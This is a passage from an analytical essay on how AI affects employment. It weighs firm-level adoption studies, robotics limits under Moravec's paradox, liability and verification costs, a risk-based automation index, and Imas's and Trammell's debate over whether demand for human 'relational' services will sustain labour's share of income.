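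Kharazian and colleagues checked 11 earlier months to see whether the two groups were growing in parallel before the first one adopted AI. For the heavy spenders' total headcount, the difference was statistically significant in 3 of those months, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance.

The small size of the AI bill is another reason for doubt. An average heavy spender has 27 employees and starts out paying $34 a month for each, or about $900 in total. A 10 per cent rise in headcount adds nearly three people, who cost about $340,000 a year at the average salary. AI can be worth far more than its price, but it seems more likely that much of the money for the AI and the new staff came from elsewhere. Venture capital funds back 34 per cent of adopters and under 10 per cent of firms that never adopted.

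The result is strongest in the information sector, which includes software companies. Heavy spenders there had 13.4 per cent more staff, and none of the 11 earlier months showed a problem. In every other sector the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Software firms may have learned to turn AI into growth before anyone else, but they have also been selling into an AI boom.

Company size matters as well as growth. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that public companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. A simple comparison of headcount at adopters and non-adopters would therefore partly reflect which firms were already large.

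### Why comparisons between firms disagree

Other studies of firms that adopted AI have found different effects on employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment at US firms that adopted AI fell sharply compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. This is nearly the opposite of the 12 per cent rise in Ramp's data. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption in Europe raised labour productivity by 4 per cent and did not reduce firms' employment.

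According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *AI and Labor Around the World* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) identifies four difficulties with such comparisons: firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption badly, firms act in anticipation, and one firm's adoption affects others.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, so studies that compare adopters with non-adopters will sometimes put firms in the wrong group. Around the end of 2025, a US Census Bureau survey found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put the figure at about 78 per cent. Ramp's records show payments, so a company whose staff use only free chatbots counts as a non-adopter.

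Anticipation of AI could distort the Ramp comparison in particular, because the study compares early adopters with later ones. A firm that plans to adopt AI next year might freeze hiring now, and a freeze among later adopters would make the early adopters look as if they were expanding because of AI. In surveys by the New York Fed, which the Federal Reserve (2026) cites, very few firms reported AI layoffs in the past year, but firms expected more layoffs and less hiring because of AI.

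A firm that adopts AI and cuts its prices can take customers from its rivals and hire more people while its industry as a whole loses jobs. A comparison of firms would still show a link between AI adoption and hiring.

Suppose a company drops four freelancers who each worked one day a week, buys AI, and hires one full-time employee to do the work with it. Ramp's payment records would show AI replacing labour, as in Stevens's first study, while the headcount figures in the second study would show a company that adopted AI and grew. Both are accurate, and the company now buys five days of work a week instead of four. If the new employee worked only two days a week, headcount would still rise by one, even though the company would be buying less work than before.

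## Work that stays with people because of cost, physical demands or responsibility

A firm can easily replace a freelancer who writes product descriptions with AI, because the work happens on a screen, mistakes rarely do much harm, and an employee can check the result in minutes. A customer who needs a roof mended or a company's accounts signed off may not care whether a person or a machine does the work, but will still need a person if no machine can do it, if the machine costs more, or if nobody will take responsibility for its mistakes.

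### Why robots lag behind chatbots

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals very good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is recent.

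Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expected AI to take over much of software engineering and mathematical research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Erdil explains that this order seems odd because people judge a task to be hard when some people are much better at it than others, as in mathematics. Picking up a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. On this view, working in person isn't enough to protect a job. Teachers and pharmacists work in person, but their jobs don't require unusual dexterity.

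Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. The pattern appears partly because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Narayanan also warns that the paradox offers false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of something machines couldn't do until it improved dramatically around 2012.

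### When people would keep physical work

In Restrepo's model, AI can do any work given enough compute, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks what happens if physical work takes vastly more compute than cognitive work. Let α be the compute needed to replace one hour of an essential physical task, L the hours people spend on it, and Q the most compute the world will ever have, each measured over a year. People keep at least part of the task if

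αL > Q

In other words, replacing them would take more compute than will ever exist. If compute grows without limit, people keep the task only if α is infinite, meaning no amount of compute can do it. Labour's share of income then settles at the share of spending that goes to physical work. Bara assumes that this spending share stays fixed however cheap cognitive work becomes. If buyers could easily make do with less physical work, labour's share of income would still fall to zero.

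If α is finite, people keep the work only for a time. In Bara's example, spending is split equally between cognitive and physical work, and compute grows by 22 per cent a year. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21. Compute takes over all the cognitive work after 11.5 years. Labour's share then stays at one half until year 92, when compute becomes worth using for physical work. Bara puts the share at zero by year 100, but the model's equations give about 17 per cent, because people keep working alongside the machines.

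The dates mean little. Bara starts with 10^22 operations a year, which is roughly what the world's AI chips can do in a second. Correcting this brings physical automation forward from year 92 to year 6. But the example also has only half a million full-time workers, and changing that to three billion as well moves the date to year 49. The figure of 10^21 operations is doubtful too, since it is about 28 times Erdil's highest estimate for an entire human brain over the same hour.

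Compute doesn't seem to be holding robots back. Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically train with about 1 per cent of the compute that leading AI models in other fields use. They can also take little compute to run. According to the newsletter writer ameliakmichael, the company Figure built its Helix robot model on a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough for a single chip.

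For a job like roofing, α is in effect infinite today, because nobody could make a robot do it just by adding chips. Soon after someone finds a method that works, α could become finite, and even low. A forecast based on compute growth would not predict this change.

### What robots can do in late 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed robots that act without human control. Some already deliver food and carry goods around warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it gets stuck. Robots were still far from being able to assemble flat-pack furniture. In the best demonstration, a robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

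They identify the main obstacle as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. A warehouse can arrange its shelves to suit a robot, but a building site changes every day. They consider speed less important because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but the longer hours only partly make up for its slowness. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so in 20 hours a robot does two to seven hours of human work.

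Robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar places. Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that in September 2026 Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before. The trials involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. The data evidently helped a great deal, but the robots still left 44 per cent of the trials unfinished, which would be unacceptable from a human cleaner.

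Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Much of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Sellers writes in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) that most humanoids are still in labs and showrooms. Factories, by comparison, use over five million industrial robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), and most of those repeat programmed movements. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

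Even a robot that works well can cost too much. Rivière and Denain estimate the price of Stretch, a robot that unloads boxes from containers, at $300,000 to $500,000. At $400,000 spread over five years, it costs $80,000 a year before power and repairs. If it replaces one person per shift at $45,000 a year, a warehouse with one shift loses money, while one with two shifts could save up to $10,000 a year. Cheaper robots or hourly rental would remove this barrier.

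### Someone who can be held liable

If a building collapses because of an engineer's calculation, the owner can sue the engineer. The engineer's insurer may pay, and the professional body may withdraw the engineer's licence. An AI system has no money or licence to lose, so the claim falls on the firm that used it or on the supplier, whose contract may exclude liability. A client or insurer may therefore insist on a qualified person even if AI can do the calculation.

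Sometimes work stays with people only because of price. Suppose a serious mistake in a report costs $10,000. A writer who charges $150 and makes such a mistake once in 500 reports costs an average of $170 a report, including mistakes. An AI that charges $50 and makes one in every 50 reports costs $250. The AI becomes cheaper once its error rate falls below 1.2 per cent, which is six times the writer's rate. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect companies to sell AI work with a guarantee, so that the buyer pays a known price for the risk.

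Some work stays with people because the law requires a human to be involved, even if AI makes fewer errors. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its annual and quarterly reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can lead to prison. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. This right has exceptions, including explicit consent, but even then the applicant can usually ask for a human to intervene.

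These rules protect few jobs. AI could prepare all of a company's accounts, and the rules would require only two human signatures. A bank needs someone with the authority to overturn a loan decision, but fewer loan officers than when people assessed every application. Employers who would save money also have a reason to ask legislators to change the rules.

### Scoring occupations by risk

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, try to measure how far the risk of mistakes limits automation. They divided 923 US occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four language models score each activity twice. The technical score runs from 0 to 3 and measures how easily AI could do the activity alone. The risk score runs from 1 for a trivial failure to 5 for one that could kill someone or bankrupt the company. Their Tech-Risk Dual-Factor Model converts the two scores into an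 automation index:

| Risk score | Technical score 3 | Technical score 2 | Technical score 1 | Technical score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each task gets the score of its least automatable activity. If four activities score 1.0 and the fifth scores 0, the whole task scores 0. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance.

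Data scientists have the highest exposure score, at 0.71, followed by editors at 0.70 and mathematicians at 0.69. Roofers and home health aides score about 0.02, and dishwashers and oral surgeons score 0. Forty-one occupations score 0.6 or higher, and 474, just over half, score below 0.3.

This ranking depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They chose the values in the table, which they describe as heuristic, so the finding that dangerous work resists automation follows largely from their choices. Using a looser or a stricter table hardly changed the order of occupations, but all three versions use the same underlying scores, which come from small models released in 2024.

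The index also doesn't distinguish responsibility from physical difficulty. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both score 0, presumably for different reasons. The instructions to the models put "critical moral and legal final decisions" in the lowest technical category, so responsibility can lower both scores for the same activity.

A panel of 31 experts checked 100 of the activities and largely agreed with the models about what AI could do, but were more cautious about risk. Where the models disagreed most with one another, experts in law and management gave an average risk score of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51. Gao and Huang did not change the models' scores. They suggest that pay will shift towards people who take on legal risk, but offer no wage data to test this.

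### Checking work instead of doing it

A person who answers for AI's work will want to check it. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, argues in Freethink's *No, AI won't take all the jobs. Here's why* that this keeps experts employed, because only someone who can do the work can tell whether the AI has done it well. Jeffries quotes the programmer Victor Taelin, who built a prototype in about three days with AI and spent 95 per cent of the time playing games. The AI still needed Taelin every 30 minutes, so by one measure it had automated none of the job.

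But if Taelin was needed for only 5 per cent of the time, one such expert could in principle supervise 20 projects. Even if switching between projects wasted half of the expert's time, they could still supervise ten. The projects would still need that expert, but not the nine or more other people who might have run them.

How much checking costs depends on the work. Catalini and colleagues write the cost as

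cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where w is the checker's pay, t is how long a mistake takes to show itself, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good choice. Experience helps people to spot problems sooner, but experienced people also cost more.

Checking work usually takes less effort than doing it when the checker can test the result without repeating the work, such as by running a program. Checking saves little when the checker has to redo the work. For example, someone who wants to know whether a summary of 50 papers has left out anything important may need to read all 50.

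The GDPval tasks described earlier each took a professional about seven hours, and checking the AI's version took 109 minutes. At those rates, 2.6 people could check AI output equal to the work of ten, not counting the time to redo failures. All ten would keep their jobs only if orders rose almost fourfold.

Firms may also check less of their output. In an example from *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), software can check 20 per cent of the output and staff have time to check half of the rest, so 60 per cent gets checked. If AI doubles the output and the firm hires nobody, staff can check only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40 per cent. Catalini and colleagues warn that this may be profitable for a firm when other people bear the losses from its mistakes.

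At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the number of peer reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them, so the quality of checking may have fallen.

Gan also scored 19,265 job tasks by whether they involve producing something or judging it. White-collar occupations that involve more producing have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no clear change after 2022. Work may be shifting from producing to judging, but employment figures don't yet show that AI has sped up the shift.

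Better automatic checks would remove this barrier. Once a firm can turn a check into a test with a clear pass mark, a machine can run it. Using one AI system to check another is riskier, because both may miss the same errors. The software company that moved most of its code review to AI has evidently decided that the risk is acceptable.

### Local knowledge and private data

AI may also fail because it lacks information that a worker has. An office manager knows which client always pays late and which supplier will deliver on a Sunday, and perhaps nobody has written this down. Other information is in confidential files or old software that an AI system can't open.

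Most of these barriers are weaker than they look. A firm can give an AI system access to its files or pay to connect it to the old software, and has to do so only once. Catalini and colleagues also point out that more compute and more public knowledge reduce the need for private data.

Knowledge that people gain from experience is harder to obtain, but experts often help to record it. An expert who writes a guide, corrects an AI's answers or labels examples is paid for that work but becomes easier to replace later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Refusing protects the expert only if colleagues with the same knowledge refuse too. Work that depends on knowledge that changes every week is safer, because someone has to keep collecting it.

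### Protected roles and protected posts

A barrier to automation can preserve an occupation while most of the people in it lose their jobs. One way to judge how many jobs it protects is to ask how many more people an employer would need if output doubled. If no robot can mend a roof, mending twice as many roofs takes about twice as many roofers. Checking twice as many AI reports may take twice as many checkers, but there were always far fewer checkers than writers. A company that doubles its sales still has only one chief executive to sign the accounts.

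Pay can fall even in trades that keep their jobs. People who lose office work can move into protected trades, just as workers crowd into the remaining human tasks in Korinek and Suh's model. If the number of roofers rose by 20 per cent, and each 1 per cent fall in pay led employers to hire only about 0.5 per cent more of them, pay would have to fall by about 31 per cent before all of them found work. Newcomers are less likely to push down oral surgeons' pay, because the job requires many years of training and a licence.

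## Work that buyers value because a person does it

Chess programs have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, yet people still pay to watch Magnus Carlsen play other humans. Programs find better moves than Carlsen does, but they haven't replaced him because spectators want a contest between people. Unlike a roofer's job, which is safe only until a machine can mend roofs, Carlsen's has survived machines that play better than he does.

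Imas uses the term *relational sector* for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. In a June 2026 discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Imas, who is now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, said that performers are a misleading example of the sector. A doctor fills in insurance forms, phones drug companies and sees patients. If AI took over all of this except telling patients the diagnosis and supporting them, and patients would pay more to have a person do that part, the doctor's job would be relational.

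Buyers' preference for human work saves a person's job only if they will pay enough extra for it. The report writer from earlier charges $150 for a report that costs $50 from a machine. A client who would pay an extra $30 because a familiar person wrote it will still buy the machine's. The writer keeps the client only if the client would pay more than $100 extra, or more than $145 extra once the machine's price falls to $5.

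Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and comfortable seats, which an automated café could also provide. The reversal is weak evidence that customers like being served by people, and it doesn't show how much they would pay for it.

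### How cheap goods could pay for human services

Imas argues that if AI lowers the prices of ordinary goods, real incomes rise because the same money buys more. People spend more of that gain on things with a high *income elasticity*, which is the percentage change in spending on something when income changes by one per cent. Food has a low income elasticity, and Imas thinks many relational services have a high one.

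Suppose an average household has $5,000 a month and spends $1,000 of it on relational services, for which the income elasticity of demand is 1.5. Wages make up 80 per cent of the cost of those services and 60 per cent of the cost of everything else. AI then takes over the production of everything else, so nobody earns a wage from it. The table shows what happens if average real income doubles or quadruples as a result.

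| Per household, per month | Before | Income doubles | Income quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $5,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Spending on relational services | $1,000 | $2,830 | $8,000 |
| Wages from relational services | $800 | $2,260 | $6,400 |
| Wages from everything else | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Total wages | $3,200 | $2,260 | $6,400 |
| Labour share | 64% | 23% | 32% |

If income quadruples, total wages double even though labour's share of income halves. Imas claims something close to this. He accepts that the labour share may well fall and argues only that it won't fall to zero, because spending and jobs will move to relational work. But if income only doubles, total wages fall by 29 per cent, although spending on relational services nearly triples. The result depends just as much on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a fourfold rise in income would leave total wages unchanged.

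The historical evidence comes from a 2021 study by Danial Lashkari, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri of how economies moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They estimated that income effects, meaning changes in what people buy as they get richer, explain over 75 per cent of the pattern, while changes in relative prices explain about a quarter. That is good evidence that richer people want different things, not just more of the same. It is weaker evidence for the relational sector, because "services" also includes banking, haulage and report writing, where few customers care who does the work.

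The price effect includes *Baumol's cost disease*, named after the economist William Baumol. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in Mozart's time, while a factory worker now makes far more in an hour. Musicians could work elsewhere, so their pay has to keep up with other jobs, and concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Schools and hospitals become more expensive for the same reason, which is why it is called a disease. Imas considers it a benefit in an automated economy, because the rising cost of human services is also income for the people who provide them.

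In Baumol's account, musicians' pay rises because other employers compete for the same people. But if AI does all the other work, those employers no longer compete for them, and the musicians' pay depends entirely on how much listeners want to hear a live quartet.

Imas also cites a 2022 US survey in which the highest-earning fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the lowest-earning fifth, with a much wider gap for restaurants, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

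### Paying more because others go without

Imas draws on the literary scholar René Girard to explain why people might never have enough human service, though they can have enough food or clothing. Girard held that we want things partly because other people want them. A desire to have what others lack is hard to satisfy, since there is always someone to compare oneself with.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports a test of this with 118 people in a university laboratory. Each wrote down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt, and a random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by understating. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people could not. This is the doubling that Imas cites, although the paper's introduction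 gives the increase as nearly 50 per cent, presumably because it compares means rather than medians.

In another of their experiments, 100 people bid online for an art print. The median bid rose from $4 to $6 if 40 of them, chosen at random, would have no chance to buy it. With this exclusion, 53 per cent of participants bid more and 22 per cent bid less. Imas's essay describes a near doubling here too, but that is true only of those who bid more, whose median rose from $5 to $9.

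A third experiment, with 446 bidders, gives the best support for Girard's idea. People offered more when more others might be shut out, but not when they knew those others wanted the print less than they did.

None of these experiments compared a person with a machine. A factory can make 100 shirts and stop, so exclusivity on its own doesn't require a human maker. Exclusivity may even reduce employment. In the online experiment, a seller whose prints cost at least $2 each to supply would have made more profit by turning away 40 per cent of the customers.

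In a newer experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints that varied in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work and 21 per cent to the value of AI-generated work. Imas and Mandel think people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

Imas gave Patel a different account, in which bidders didn't care whether an AI print was the only copy or one of 500. That conflicts with the 21 per cent gain from exclusivity, unless he was describing another version of the experiment. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value to the human's work than to the AI's.

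### What people say about AI work and what they buy

People tend to think less of creative work when they learn that AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that this held for several kinds of writing and that attempts to reduce the effect failed. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found the same bias even against art that a person made with AI's help. Most teachers and therapists will presumably use AI too, so the bias could also affect how people value their work.

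People's opinion of a work can differ from what they will pay for it, though. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it. Columbia Business School describes research in which participants rated art labelled as human-made more highly only when they saw it next to art labelled as AI-generated. If AI work becomes so common that nobody labels it, the human label could gain value because it is rare, or lose value because people stop comparing the two.

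Buyers may also like the AI's work better. *Creative destruction* (2026) reports a market experiment in which people and an AI designed games and consumers said what they would pay for them. The consumers preferred the AI's games, even when the researchers made it very obvious that no human had been involved. The first group of consumers had also designed games, so they might have been reluctant to reward human rivals, but the result was the same when the researchers included people who had never designed one. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports that the arrival of AI pictures on a real image marketplace increased sales and displaced human creators.

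People use games and stock images without thinking much about who made them, so these products are hard cases for Imas's argument. They are also much more typical of paid creative work than a unique print is.

### From art prints to nurses and teachers

The art experiments support the general claim that knowing who made something can change its price, but they are weak evidence that patients would pay for a human nurse. People value a print partly because others can't have it, and few patients value a nurse for that reason. Patients want competence, attention and perhaps the feeling that somebody cares, which an experiment on exclusivity doesn't measure.

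The buyer and the recipient are also often different. Someone who wants a print pays for it, but governments and insurers pay for much of the world's teaching and nursing. A patient may badly want a human nurse, while the insurer may consider only that a machine costs a third as much.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) studied emotional support, a service in which human contact ought to matter. Participants considered whether they would choose a person or an AI, and in two of the experiments the researchers then assigned them to a live conversation with one or the other. After exclusions, 415 people had talked to a human and 529 to an AI, either ChatGPT or Claude. The AI's support was better only when people had chosen it. The same service can therefore be worth less to someone who didn't want it from a machine, which is decent evidence for Imas's view.

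However, the human listeners were other participants, not therapists, so the study compares AI with a sympathetic stranger. Talking to an AI also shifted people's preferences even if they hadn't chosen it. The preferences people state before using an AI service may therefore predict poorly what they will want afterwards.

### Why Trammell expects labour's share to fall

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives both sides of the argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). The case for labour starts from a consumer whose satisfaction is

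u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Here K is the quantity of goods that machines make and L is the quantity of services that only people can provide. This consumer doesn't care much about human services, which can add at most 1 to u, while machine-made goods can add up to 10. But the supply of people is fixed, while the number of machines grows. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the consumer, the share of spending that goes to people is 9 per cent when K is 1 and 52 per cent when K is 5. It reaches 99 per cent when K is 10, because the consumer then has so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing.

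Trammell thinks this future is unlikely, mainly because K is not a single product. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new products such as cars and smartphones, and the total wage bill for arts, entertainment and recreation in the United States is still less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Similarly, Coca-Cola can restrict the supply of its original drink as it likes, but that drink's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today because other firms kept inventing alternatives.

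Hubmer's research, which Imas cites in support, shows that richer households buy more labour-intensive things, but that the US labour share has fallen as the country has grown richer because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argues that the spending of today's billionaires is weak evidence of how ordinary people will spend once they are equally rich. A very rich person in medieval England spent heavily on human attention partly because there was so little else to buy.

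Buyers' time also limits demand for this work. Going to a concert or talking with a human tutor takes time, while owning a robot-made chair doesn't. If AI entertainment becomes good enough, some people wouldn't go to a concert even if it were free. Trammell compares this with a free ride on a slow, bumpy horse, which few people would now choose over a car.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, and that craftsmen lost their customers to factories when most households could afford only the cheapest shirt. Teaching and nursing have grown enormously since the Middle Ages, but no machine could do them during that time, so their growth doesn't show that people would choose a human over an equally good machine. Trammell concedes that the preference for humans might turn out to be strong enough, as it has in chess. History can't settle this, because until recently buyers had that choice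 in hardly any services.

### If the machine is much better, or nobody can tell

Comparing a person with an equally good machine may overstate how much buyers will prefer people, because the machine could be better. Restrepo asks whether readers would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best, knew them perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour, and whether they would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In Restrepo's model, the cost of compute puts a ceiling on wages, and the human touch raises that ceiling but does not remove it.

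The example of the sick child is persuasive because the parents want a cure, and the doctor's humanity is a small part of what they are buying. It is less persuasive for a funeral, a football match or a friend's cooking. Nor can a chess program replace Carlsen for people who want to watch him play, however much compute it uses. Most of the jobs on Imas's list are between these extremes. A machine might take over the part of a doctor's work where results matter most while a person keeps the rest.

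Buyers also need to know whether a person did the work. A seller who can pass off a $5 AI illustration as a $150 human one has a strong reason to do so, and once buyers suspect this, they will stop paying extra for any illustration sold as human-made. Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become an occupation. Customers can see who is doing live and in-person work, which gives it an advantage at least until robots look human.

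Buyers may also stop caring whether a person does the work. In the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, published in 2026, about 2,400 people said what they would pay for AI to take over tasks. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, though they did not offer significantly larger amounts. If that link is causal and trust grows with experience, the market for human alternatives will shrink. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might have the opposite effect, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. That would take many generations, too long to matter to anyone choosing a career now.

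### Customers who still have an income

The table above used average household income, but if machines do most of the work, much of that income goes to their owners. Patel pointed out that people who sell human services to one another also buy machine-made goods, while the machines buy nothing from them. Suppose relational workers spend 40 cents of every dollar they earn on each other's services and 60 cents on goods from automated firms. They can earn $1,000 only if the owners of those firms spend $600 on human services. If the owners spend nothing on them, the workers' income shrinks toward zero with each round of spending.

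Imas expects the owners of capital to spend, because the rich already buy handmade clothes and hire personal trainers. Patel answered that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth stays invested in Meta. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, so their tastes will determine what the economy produces. In the past, such fortunes tended to break up after the owner died, as the heirs spent the money or gave it away.

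Imas has also argued that a collapse in demand is unlikely to shrink the economy, since that would require the owners to stop both spending and investing. But investment needn't employ anyone if robots build the data centres, so the economy can grow quickly even while baristas have few customers.

His argument applies mainly to rich countries. Poorer ones that lost their export income to automation, the danger Korinek described, would also lose the money to pay for human services. Most relational work is also hard to export, because a childminder in Nairobi can't look after a child in Chicago. Imas thinks cheap AI might instead let poorer countries skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking spread there faster than in Germany.

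### Enough jobs, and good enough ones

Imas calculates that education, care, hospitality and similar sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, close to a third of all payroll jobs. That total counts everyone in those sectors, including hospital billing clerks and hotel bookkeepers, whom no patient or guest would pay extra to keep. About 110 million people work in other jobs. If a quarter of them needed to move into these sectors, employment there would have to grow by 55 per cent. Spending would have to grow at least as much to keep pay from falling, and pay for childcare and hotel work is already low.

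People who lose their jobs to machines often find others, but not always good ones. Imas mentions American telephone operators, whose work disappeared gradually between 1920 and 1940. Most found other jobs, at lower pay. Many portrait painters similarly lost their livelihoods to photography. Imas discusses photography in *Someday we will all be artists* to show that art flourished once cameras took over realistic likenesses, which is true, but a sector can thrive without employing the people who need the work.

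Pay within relational work would probably be very unequal. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, expects such work to split into many small fields, each with its own stars and idea of excellence, and thinks people with strong social skills would gain most. The best reviewer of fountain pens can serve every enthusiast in the world, which leaves little demand for the tenth best. This effect is weaker for in-person work, because even an outstanding nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. That also makes nursing a more plausible source of mass employment than work done for an online audience.

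Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational, and proposed that researchers collect it by offering people several versions of the same service at different prices. A patient might choose between a $20 appointment run entirely by AI, a $60 appointment in which a doctor explains the AI's diagnosis, and a $150 appointment with a doctor throughout. These choices would be most useful to researchers if patients paid with their own money and had already used the AI version for a few months.

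Across the whole economy, hours worked and pay are more reliable measures of demand for human work than spending. If the price of music lessons rises by 50 per cent and families take as many as before, spending on lessons rises by half but no jobs are created. Following the same households as they get richer would be better than comparing rich and poor households in a single year. Even then, as Patel noted, nobody can measure how much people will want products that don't exist yet, such as a drug that AI has still to invent. Trammell expects such products to compete with the music teacher.
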